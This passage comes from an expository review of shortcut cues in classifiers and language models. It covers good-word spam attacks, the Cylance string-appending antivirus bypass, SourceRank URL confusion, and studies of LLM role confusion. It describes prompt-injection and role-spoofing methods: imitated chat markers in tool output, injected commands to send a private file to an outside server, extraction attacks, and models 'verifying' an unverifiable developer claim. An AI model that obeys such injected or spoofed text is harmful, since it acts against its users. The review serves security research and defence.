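The maximum entropy filter, which was more accurate than naive Bayes, was slightly harder to fool when the attacker had no feedback, but about three times as easy to fool when the attacker could test words. Its weights were no larger on average than those of naive Bayes, but its most extreme weights were larger. Adding its strongest legitimate-looking feature moved the median spam message 63% of the way to the threshold for passing the filter, compared with 13% for the strongest such feature in naive Bayes.

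The difference probably comes from how the two filters handle words that occur together. Naive Bayes counts "cheap", "pills" and "pharmacy" as separate evidence, although the second and third add little to the first. Typical spam therefore scores far above the threshold, and a single good word offsets little of the excess. Maximum entropy divides the weight among overlapping words and reserves large weights for words that add new information. This makes it a better predictor, but it also makes it rely heavily on a few words, which an attacker can find and copy.

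To make a maximum entropy filter harder to fool, Lowd and Meek trained it with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60 to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. A still heavier penalty might have helped more, but made the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

Lowd and Meek prove in *Adversarial Learning* that for any linear filter with yes-or-no features, an attacker who has one blocked and one accepted message can find an accepted version of the spam with less than twice the smallest possible number of changes. The attacker starts from the accepted message and undoes every difference from the spam that isn't needed to get through the filter. They then replace any two remaining differences with a single new one whenever the message still gets through. When neither step is possible, the number of changes is within the bound. The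 number of test messages grows only as a power of the number of features, whereas trying every combination of words would take exponentially many.

Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining to be the only effective defence. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the attacker can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain them. It could also give random wrong answers to confuse the attacker's tests, but the attacker can repeat each test and average the results, while real users suffer the errors. In a trial that added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 to each message, the attack cut the spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63 to 87% and the spam that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on disguised spam, both blocked about as much as before the attack. But the test used the same word lists as the retraining, and the simulated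 spammer never looked for new words. Against a spammer who did, retraining would work only if it happened faster than the spammer could find them.

### Game strings in malware

In July 2019, two researchers at the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber showed that an additive attack also worked on a commercial neural network. They attacked CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from a company BlackBerry had recently bought. The product relied on machine learning more than most of its rivals.

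Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers reverse-engineered the product. The product turned each program into 7,000 features, combined these into 256 numbers, then into another 256, and finally into one score. The log file showed scores on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. Changing most of the features looked like a lot of work because they depended on how each program was built. But many others depended only on the strings (runs of readable text) in the file, which the product looked up in a large table.

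The table held only hashes, scrambled versions of the strings that are hard to turn back into text, so the researchers had to guess where trusted strings might come from. They found a clue in a separate list Cylance had added, of a few dozen kinds of program for which the product could override the network's verdict, presumably to correct earlier mistakes. One entry named an online game, later identified as Rocket League. The researchers reasoned that Cylance might also have retrained the network to accept that game, and so biased it towards the game's strings.

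They bought the game, extracted its strings and appended them to a copy of Mimikatz, a tool that steals Windows passwords. The score went from −852 to +999, and the tool still ran. They compared the game's strings with the product's table, which let them cut the added data from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes with no loss of effect.

They had first considered making malware resemble an entry on the exception list, but judged that this was unlikely to work. The list accepted a file only if its features as a whole were close to those of a known program, and malicious features would have made the file too different. The network's sums didn't require this overall similarity, so an attacker could leave the malicious features in place and outweigh them.

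All ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 got past Cylance's antivirus, but reports differ on the success rate for a wider set of 384 malicious files. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) puts it at about 84%, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* puts it at over 83%. Both figures fit 321 or 322 files. Skylight Cyber's figure of 88.54%, or 340 files, comes from a second run in which the researchers added the strings several times. The average score also rose between the runs, from about 630 to 750. Repetition could help because a string in the table raised or lowered the values of certain features, so a second copy could shift them again.

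The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects and publishes reports of software flaws, gives a figure of "approximately 85%" in its vulnerability notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). This looks like the result of the first run, rounded. The notice also gives a 50% "bypass creation success rate" from Cylance's internal testing. That figure is harder to reconcile, because Cylance didn't publish the files or strings it used, and the phrase may refer to the share of attempts to devise a bypass that succeeded rather than the share of malware that got through. The center concluded that the attacker's effort would be low at either rate.

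Skylight Cyber called the bypass universal, although its best run left 44 of the 384 files blocked. BlackBerry (2019) replied that the technique worked only "in limited circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with the 50% success rate in BlackBerry's own tests.

To fix the problem, BlackBerry's engineers added checks to the parser, which extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score. They also changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

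The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar attacks more laborious, but doubted that it would do more, because the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on a reasonable analogy with structurally similar networks that researchers had fooled in face recognition and in vision for self-driving cars. But it acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts an attacker more than that of an image does.

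BlackBerry (2019) announced in September that SE Labs, an independent testing firm, had altered common malware using Skylight Cyber's technique and others, and that the updated product had caught every variation. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement doesn't give the number of files. That same month, however, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

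Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that a model that learns what good files look like can overestimate how much their attributes prove. The Skylight researcher Adi Ashkenazy thought the bias towards games would be hard to undo because it had a purpose. Without it, the product would presumably go back to blocking games.

### Borrowed reputations on PyPI

The additive weakness doesn't depend on machine learning. Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download shared code, so programmers need a way to tell good packages from malicious ones. One aid is SourceRank, a score from the website Libraries.io that adds up 18 metrics of popularity and quality. Researchers have used it to check packages that ChatGPT and Copilot recommend. People chose the metrics and their weights by hand, so training can't have introduced a shortcut.

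In *SourceBroken*, Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues examined how an attacker could raise each of the metrics. Many take almost no effort to raise. For example, a package gains one point for having a readme file, one for a version number of at least 1.0.0, and one for a release in the last six months.

The most useful trick is to list the address of someone else's code repository as the malicious package's own. Libraries.io doesn't check that the repository belongs to the package, so the package inherits that repository's readme, contributors and stars (a form of public approval on the code-hosting site GitHub). Montaruli and colleagues call this URL confusion, and it affects 5 of the 18 metrics.

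Under the published formulas, borrowing the address of a popular repository can add about nine points to a package's score before rounding. The score includes the base-10 logarithm of the number of stars and half the base-10 logarithm of the number of contributors. The repository of *requests*, a popular Python library, has more than 50,000 stars and 600 contributors, which gives about 4.7 and 1.4 points. The other three metrics can add one point each. The average benign package in the study's recent collection scored 7.75 in total.

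Only a few metrics are hard to fake. A package gets a point for being at least six months old, so an attacker has to wait. It gets more points if other packages depend on it, but the attacker would have to create those packages. Adding Libraries.io subscribers would require fake accounts.

Montaruli and colleagues then tested how well the score separated malicious from benign packages. On MalwareBench, an existing research collection, malicious packages averaged −2.09 and benign ones 9.21, and the best threshold gave an F1 score of 94.5%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious packages caught.) They also collected everything uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, including 210 malicious packages and 48,456 benign ones with scores. On this data, the same threshold gave an F1 of 3.66%, and even the best threshold gave only 14.87%.

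The main cause was a missing penalty, not imitation. SourceRank subtracts 5 points from a package that PyPI has removed, and the malicious packages in MalwareBench already had this penalty. In the newer collection, Libraries.io had marked only 6 of the 210 packages as removed, five months after the collection ended. When Montaruli and colleagues applied the missing penalties, F1 rose to 80%. The score had seemed to work on malicious packages because PyPI had already removed them. It was least informative about packages that people could still download, which are the ones they need to know about.

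### What the attacker has to know and pay

The success figures are hard to compare across these cases because one is a share of blocked spam, another a share of malware files and the third a change in a reputation score, but the attackers' effort is easier to compare.

| Case | What the attacker needs to know | Tries against the target | What each copy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good words without feedback | Which words are common in ordinary text and rare in spam | None | 112 or 149 words per message, with the best source |
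| Good words with feedback | Whether each test message got through | About 3,000 to 69,000 | 9 to 59 words per message |
| Cylance | How the model scores files, from a copy of the product | No limit, on the attacker's own computer | 60 kilobytes of strings per file |
| SourceRank | The list of metrics | None | One web address per package |

An attacker does the research and testing once but has to copy the cues into every harmful input. Whether the research and testing are worthwhile depends on how many harmful inputs they will serve. Lowd and Meek think sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million spams through, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

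The Cylance attack needed by far the most knowledge and was close to a white-box attack. Even so, Ashkenazy said that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber published the list of strings, so anyone facing an unpatched copy could then use the attack without understanding the model.

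Keeping a cue secret protects it only until one capable person works it out. The difficulty of copying a cue is a longer-lasting obstacle, and it depends on what the format lets an attacker add without side effects. Text at the end of a program doesn't stop it from running, and a false repository address doesn't affect the code in a package. Padding is less convenient in an email, where a thousand extra words make the message much longer. An attacker has to wait six months to meet SourceRank's age requirement, which makes the requirement closer to what economists call a costly signal.

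### What real attackers have done

Researchers carried out the spam experiments and the Cylance bypass, so neither shows how often criminals use such methods. Lowd and Meek's experiment does offer indirect evidence that spammers had already tried adding random dictionary words. Those words failed against the filters, which could only have learned to associate them with spam from spam that contained them.

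Montaruli and colleagues found that 15 of 210 malicious PyPI packages, about 7%, gave the address of a legitimate repository. These packages had an average SourceRank of 10, compared with 7.75 for benign packages, and the highest scored 15. In MalwareBench the share was 4.2%, and the paper describes the technique as emerging.

That trend is weak evidence because it rests on only fifteen packages, and several belonged to the same campaigns, including four that pointed to one cryptocurrency trading library. Three others pointed to PyPI's own sample project, a template for new packages, and their authors may just have left the template's address in place. Even the deliberate links might have been meant to fool people rather than SourceRank. Some of the packages had names close to the real library's, and a programmer who follows the link finds a respectable project.

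*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the signs that readers use to judge an email and the ways phishers can fake them. A sender can choose any display name, and some email programs show that name without the address. The sender can also put any address in the "From" field, although receiving servers can reject such forgeries if the imitated organisation uses DMARC, an email authentication system.

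One technique in the catalogue gets around that check without forging anything. The attacker shares a document through a legitimate file-sharing service and puts a phishing link in the invitation. The service's own servers send the message, so the sender's address is real. Like URL confusion, this technique uses a real reputation to win trust for something that reputation doesn't cover. Veit and colleagues describe the mechanisms but don't measure how well they work or how often attackers use them.

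Some malware authors have also begun to include text aimed at language models. Check Point Research examined a 2025 sample containing text meant to influence an AI model analysing the file. It did not work on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Check Point Research speculated that the author's motive was practical interest, technical curiosity or a personal statement.

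## How do language models decide who is speaking to them?

The role markers in a language model's input are meant to show who is speaking. But models also rely on cues that anyone can copy, such as a message's style and its position in the conversation.

### Markers and the instruction hierarchy

A program called a chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). It puts a marker and the name of the message's role before each message. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that these markers are special tokens that only the template can produce. If a web page contains the same characters, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens, so the copy never exactly matches the real marker.

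A model could identify the source of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role name that follows the token. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, needs only two layers to do this, as Edelman and colleagues point out, and current models have far more.

Early language models had no roles. They only continued text, so a model given the question "What is 1+1?" might reply with another question. Ye and colleagues recount that users got answers by starting lines with "User:" and "Assistant:", and that developers later replaced these labels with markers that users can't type.

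A marker has no authority until a model is trained to give it some. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to prioritize system text over user text, and user text over tool text, a ranking they called the "instruction hierarchy". Developers now train most tool-using models in a similar way.

In ordinary conversations, short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools, so a model that relies on style to identify the speaker's role makes about as few mistakes as one that relies on role markers. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't favour the intended rule, as was also the case for the network that sorted stars from moons by their position.

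### Shortcuts learned in role training

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether training on the hierarchy teaches a model to use roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on data that followed the hierarchy. They then wrote system prompts for assistants in ten fields, such as finance and law. Each prompt included a rule about which requests to refuse, and the user made one of those requests. In one version, the user's message also contained a command to ignore the rule. In the other, the same command came at the end of the system prompt, which gave it the developer's authority.

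The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the command came from the user and 99.2% of the time when it came from the system prompt. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. The training made the model less sensitive to roles, apparently because it learned to refuse any command of this kind. The test had only 50 samples, and a system prompt that sets a rule and then cancels it has no obviously correct reading. Still, the rise from 74% to 99.2% is hard to explain if the model had learned to give the system role more weight.

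Most tests can't detect this problem because the attacks appear only in the user role, in both training and testing, so a model can pass by recognising attacks. Wang and colleagues therefore trained models only on harmless examples and tested them on attacks, so the models had no attack patterns to memorise.

The training set had about 2,300 examples, with 50 different system prompts. In each example, the user's message could be read as either data or a request. For instance, one system prompt asked the model to classify a question as being about fact, opinion or hypothesis, and the user's message asked what would happen if humans could live forever. The right response was "Hypothetical", rather than an answer to the question. The main model was Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

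In the test, the system prompt instructed the model to check for a password, and the user's message was an attempt to get past the check or extract the prompt. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to do this. The table shows how often Llama 3 resisted them.

| Attack set | No fine-tuning | Basic fine-tuning | With swapped examples added | Basic data, with position gap |
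|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

Basic fine-tuning helped a great deal, but Wang and colleagues noticed that the model still failed on some easy attacks. For example, it would obey a user who asked for a grammar check when the system prompt had asked only for a password check. Grammar checking resembled the tasks given as system instructions in training. The model seemed to have learned to identify instructions by the type of task rather than by the role that gave them.

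To check whether the model used roles, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user roles in their validation examples. A model that used roles should have answered quite differently after the swap, but the answers stayed largely the same. They then added swapped examples to the training data, which taught the model to ignore the user's text even when it looked like a typical instruction. Resistance to the Tensor Trust extraction attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

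The improved model had another shortcut. Developers often begin a system prompt with general remarks, such as telling the model that it is an AI assistant, before stating the task. When Wang and colleagues put such remarks before the password instruction, the model began to obey the user. The share of attacks it resisted fell from 100% to below 50% in one set. The remarks did much less harm when placed after the instruction.

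Wang and colleagues found that the extra sentences affected the model because they moved the instruction away from the start of the text, not because of what they said. Inserting meaningless filler had the same effect, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. In both tests, the effect grew with the distance between the instruction and the start of the text. The model had learned to give authority to whatever came first, and it treated the rest of the system prompt and the user's message as equals.

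More varied training examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect that any training set will leave some shortcut for models to find. They suspect the markers are too weak a signal. Models see few of them in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, but become very good at recognising the start of a text.

Their remedy strengthens the signal by leaving a gap in the position numbers. If the system prompt ends at position 8, the user's message would normally start at 9. With a gap of 512, it starts at 521, and the numbers then continue in order. This puts every token of the user's message far from every token of the system prompt in position number. An attacker can't undo this by typing, because the software assigns the numbers.

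With the basic training data, the gap raised resistance to Tensor Trust extraction from 33% to 62% in Llama 3 and from 70% to 92% in Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. It helped less against hijacking, raising resistance from 33% to 37% in Llama 3 and from 37% to 50% in Gemma 2. Swapped examples helped Llama 3 more than the gap did. When Wang and colleagues trained on the swapped examples and then put general sentences before the instruction, models with the gap still resisted more attacks than models without it. Llama 3's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell slightly, from 98% to 96 or 97%.

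In these experiments, everything the user writes counts as data, but a normal assistant has to obey its user most of the time. Edelman and colleagues also note that nobody tested this remedy or similar ones against text that imitates the markers.

### Reading the role from inside the model

When a model follows instructions from the wrong party, it may have misidentified the speaker, or it may have identified the speaker correctly and followed the instructions anyway. Its output looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues used role probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads.

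They took passages of ordinary web text and put each one in five different pairs of tags, for the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool roles. (Models that reason write out their working before they answer, and this text has its own role.) For each token *t*, the model computes a list of numbers *h*ₜ, and the probe uses weighted sums of these numbers to estimate the probability of each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought":

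CoTness(*t*) = P(reasoning | *h*ₜ)

"Userness" and "Toolness" are the corresponding probabilities for the user and tool roles. The five copies of each passage in this training set differ only in their tags, so the probe has to learn what the tags change inside the model. A probe trained on real conversations would be hard to interpret, because reasoning there has both its own tag and its own style, and the probe could learn either.

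Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the final answers. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still had a CoTness of 83%. They then put the whole conversation inside user tags. The reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of 2%, whereas it should have looked like user text if the model tracked the tags.

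The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong. So text that sounds like reasoning changes the model's internal state in much the same way as the reasoning tag does, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. In gpt-oss-20b, even a missing space before a word can raise its CoTness, because genuine reasoning starts right after a marker, with no space.

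The result held for other roles and models. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages in tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a fake request. In four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, Userness was still 76 to 88%, and Toolness never went above 20%.

Position matters as well as style. The probability of the system role fell steadily the later a token appeared in the text, and inserting system tags made no difference. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that text closer to the start has more authority, though the two groups used different models and methods.

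Ye and colleagues found that text written in the style of a model's own reasoning weakened safety refusals in every model they tested. Most of the effect disappeared when the same argument was written in plainer language.

### Does role confusion cause injections to succeed?

If a model obeys injected text because it mistakes the text for a user's, commands with higher Userness should succeed more often. To test this, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 wrappers for a single command to send a private file to an outside server. Some wrappers explicitly claimed that the command came from the user. They hid the wrapped commands in web pages that a model had to summarise, and measured the Userness of the command without its wrapper.

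In 1,000 attempts, the model obeyed 2% of the time when Userness (how strongly it represented the command as coming from the user) was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of all wrappers but all of the top 5% by Userness. Merely claiming to be the user changed how the model represented the command.

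Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, studied two other models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and found a similar link between how much injected text resembles the system role and whether the injection works. They measured the resemblance with a probe. Its scores distinguished successful injections from harmless text with an AUC of 0.822 in Qwen3.6 and 0.802 in Gemma 4. For failed injections, the AUCs were 0.631 and 0.757, respectively.

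This support is weaker than it looks because the wording added to some attacks could raise both the probe's reading and the chance of success. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some of the failures with versions that presented the instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successes for Gemma 4. They also warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack may explain part of the result.

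A correlation also doesn't show whether the model acts on what the probe measures. Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated part of Ye and colleagues' work with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. He reported on the forum LessWrong that the main effects were in the same direction. He then asked whether changing what the probe measures would change the model's behavior, or whether the measurement only predicts it.

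Mogford used text that imitated the model's reasoning, both in its original style and reworded in a plainer one. One of his methods was steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while the text stays the same. Steering along the probe's direction changed the CoTness but not the model's behaviour, which seemed to suggest that CoTness is only an indicator and does not cause the behaviour. But steering along a direction he had built specifically to change behaviour barely worked either. The success rate of the plain version fell from 25% to 19%, when it should have risen, so his steering was evidently too weak to show whether CoTness affects behaviour.

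His other method, patching, replaces the activations for a passage with those from a different run. Putting the plain version's activations into the styled run cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size lowered it by as much, so this test couldn't show that role was responsible.

Mogford still leans towards the view that the probe is like a thermometer, measuring something that accompanies success without causing it, for two reasons. About 95% of the internal difference between the styled and plain versions lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and the probe stopped predicting success when he compared only passages in the same style. He tested just 16 requests on one model, and he calls the question unresolved.

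One of the role confusion paper's authors agreed that the probe's directions are only measurements and said that their early steering successes had not proved robust. The causal claim rests instead on the experiment with the fixed command, which uses the wrapper around the command like an instrumental variable in economics. Researchers who can't control a cause directly can vary something that influences it and see whether the outcome changes too. Here the wrapper influences the perceived role, and the outcome is whether the model obeys. The author argued that any alternative cause would have to change with both real tags and false claims about the speaker, and also affect obedience, and would therefore be perceived role under another name, or part of it.

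The weak point is the assumption that the wrapper affects obedience only through the perceived role, which it must do to serve as an instrumental variable. A wrapper could also make the command more prominent or more like an instruction, whoever gave it. The author could argue that looking like an instruction is part of looking like a user, but then the disagreement is largely about how to define a role. Keeping the command fixed does rule out the possibility that some commands were inherently more likely to be obeyed than others. The author conceded that the experiments with imitated reasoning are harder to interpret, since rewording a passage changes many things at once.

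### Are there role boundaries inside the model?

Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations, but their probes can't establish this. A high CoTness shows that style and tags affect the same directions, though the model could still record the true tag in another. To show that the boundary is absent, one would have to vary style and tag independently and find that a probe trained to detect the tag fails.

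The tags had some effect even in the study's own data. In one of the four models, correctly tagged user text had a Userness of 99.7%, higher than any of the four reached under tool tags.

Models' behaviour is better evidence that they retain information about roles. In 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, ranked developers' instructions above users'. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open models do the same. They wrote 41 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to answer in plain prose or in JSON, a data format, and chose instructions that a program could check to see which one the model had followed. They put one instruction in the system role and the other in the user role, then compared the results with runs that put both in the user's message.

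In three models, the system role clearly added authority. Gemma 4 31B followed the system's instruction 45 percentage points more often than it followed the first of two instructions in a user's message. For gpt-oss-20b, the model in the tomato conversation, the difference was 20 points. These models probably still retain some information about the tags. But three others, including Llama 3.1 8B, followed an instruction less often when it came from the system, and in the remaining two the system role made almost no difference.

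When system and user instructions conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system in only 10% of cases. A probe on its activations just before it answered predicted which side it would take with 97% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that knew only the instructions, their wording and which side each was on reached 80%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal signal for resolving the conflict, even though the user usually wins. That signal isn't quite a record of who is speaking, because the model's activations must already differ depending on whether it is about to write JSON or prose.

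They also tried steering Llama 3.1 8B on four of the pairs. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share of answers that followed the system only from 13% to 16%. Steering with the average of four other probe directions raised it to 53%. A direction that predicts behaviour well can therefore do little to change it, so Mogford's failure with the probe's direction is weak evidence about whether role matters.

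*Who is In Charge?* (2025) looked inside a model and found that the signal for conflicts between system and user appears earlier than the signal for conflicts between social authorities, and in a different direction. The distinction between roles evidently leaves its own trace in the model. But the paper also cites evidence that models obey the main instruction less reliably when the system role backs it than when a social authority does.

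Cues other than style can also override a tag. Edelman and colleagues distinguish cues in a message's content, such as its style and meaning, from cues in its structure, such as text that resembles a marker. They tested the two separately by asking models whether a particular message had come from a tool. They merged several real messages into one to mislead the models by content, and put imitation markers around random web text, which has no style typical of any role, to mislead them by structure.

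Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes on misleading content but failed on imitated structure, whereas GPT-5.4 had more trouble with content. According to Edelman and colleagues, *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of 14 open models, also finds that different models follow different cues. The claim that models recognise roles by style alone is therefore too simple for newer models.

Imitations of user messages that combine content and structure work on nearly all the models tested. Edelman and colleagues placed such imitations in tool output and tested six models on simulated office tasks. Models refuse some harmful instructions even from a real user, so the table compares how often each model followed the same instructions from the user and from the imitation.

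| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when the imitation asked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

For four of the six models, an imitated user had about as much authority as a real one. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the imitation succeeded 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95% of the time against every other model. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any text, unfiltered. A product that removes marker-like text from web pages would be harder to attack.

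Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, initially failed on both misleading content and imitated markers, and training it against one did little to improve its performance on the other. After Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned it against misleading content, it handled new examples of such content very well, but its accuracy on a few types of imitated marker rose only to 36.2%, and it still failed on imitations of Qwen's own markers. Fine-tuning it against imitated markers gave no protection against misleading content.

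A two-layer model that they trained from scratch on artificial conversations suggests why. After ordinary training, it judged roles by the nearby content and ignored imitated markers. Training against misleading content made it look for markers instead, but it didn't learn to tell real ones from copies. It became vulnerable to a cue that had never fooled it before. (Edelman and colleagues also turned role probes into a detector that compares the role a model perceives with the true one.)

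### Passing a test that the model invented

An attacker can also claim authority without imitating a role. Someone typing in the user role may tell the model that they are its developer. The tags can't show whether this is true, because they identify the channel and not the person using it.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told each of five models that it was talking to its developer. All five rejected the claim at first. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that only a real developer could answer. If a model did so, they asked it to mark the answers and decide whether the claim was true.

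| Model | Wrote a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Accepted the claim |

Claude declined to ask questions because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen and Mistral asked about topics such as training data and internal tools, and some of their questions required non-public information. Abbas and Xu answered with published facts about the models and detailed engineering explanations. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond public knowledge and welcomed the claimant back to the team.

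Asking technical questions to check whether someone is a developer is circular, because the model writes the questions and judges the answers without any record to compare them with. Harder questions wouldn't help, since a technically convincing answer can come from published documents, a leak or another language model. Detailed technical talk is a cue associated with developers, and here the models asked for it themselves.

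The verdicts had no visible effect on what the models would do. When asked, Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status brought no extra access or permissions, but a model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong. Llama 3.2 went on to claim that it could see its hidden settings and the infrastructure it ran on, though some of the infrastructure it described didn't match the Windows computer running it. It still refused to give out passwords or keys, but it may not have had any.

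Abbas and Xu don't state how many times they ran each conversation, so the differences between models could partly be chance. They also offered "Verified" as one of the possible verdicts, and a model may have chosen it to play along with a game the user proposed. The experiment shows that some models will issue such a verdict, but not how often they do so or how much they would rely on it later.

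The main danger arises when other software relies on the model's judgment about who is speaking. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations might record that a user is a verified developer, and could then treat that note as fact in a later conversation. Abbas and Xu recommend that a model respond to claims about identity by stating that it cannot verify them, and that only a system outside the model be able to change a user's recorded identity.

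## How do language models decide which source or answer to believe?

A language model that correctly identifies a web page as outside material still has to decide whether to believe it. Search assistants have to do this whenever they retrieve two pages that contradict each other. A similar problem arises when developers use a language model as an "LLM judge" to score answers or pick the better of two. Developers rely on these verdicts to compare and train other models.

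When a language model decides which source or answer to believe, it may see a provenance label, which states who made the content or where it comes from. Anyone can type such a label. To measure its influence, researchers change only the label and see how much the model's decision changes.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Real sources are hard to study because models have read so much about them. If a model believes one newspaper over another, the cause could be the papers' politics, their fame or the particular story. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They showed each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in a single value, such as a date of birth, and both values were equally plausible. They made 7,440 of these pairs.

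They then attributed the tables to fictional government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and asked a multiple-choice question about the disputed value. For each pair they compared the probability that the model gave to answer A with and without the labels:

source preference = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

If the labels raise the probability of A from 50% to 70%, the model's preference for A's source is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without labels removes any preference for value A that has nothing to do with the source. Models also tend to favour a particular position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

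All 13 models in the study preferred a claim with a source to one marked as having none. They generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation and social media accounts with a larger stated following. A person's academic title, age and gender made little difference.

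Nothing in the tables showed which value was right, so a careful reader would have declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking of sources.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

The ranking was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's claim with a conflicting claim from social media, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table shows how much each change shifted the models' preference on average.

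| Change to the social media side | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| A second user named above the same table | 6 points |
| A second copy of the table, from a second user | 34 points |
| A second copy of the table, from the same user | 30 points |

Both kinds of copying led all 13 models to prefer the social media claim. A second independent source is a good reason to believe a claim, but the same source repeating it is not. Yet the models responded strongly to a second copy and weakly to a second name. An attacker who can't pass as a government agency could therefore get a similar result by posting a claim twice.

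Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as it had originally given when no table was repeated. Fine-tuning and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 78 to 79% in two tests on source types that were not in the training data. In one of those tests, the combination also weakened the model's preference for government sources over unattributed claims, from about 30 points to 22.

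The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have worked too. On the web, pages repeat each other in different words, which makes duplicates harder to find, and nobody has tested the fine-tuned model on such pages. The effect sizes are also a poor guide to current assistants, because newer generations have superseded all four model families in the study and the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

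Models also show these preferences with real sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that the preferences sometimes override the content completely, vary with the model and the setting, and often persist despite simple prompts meant to remove them.

### Newspaper mastheads in screenshots

Some models read web pages as images, so they see a publisher's name and logo as a person would. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of six neutral news articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top. They asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the news source was credible and trustworthy, and compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no".

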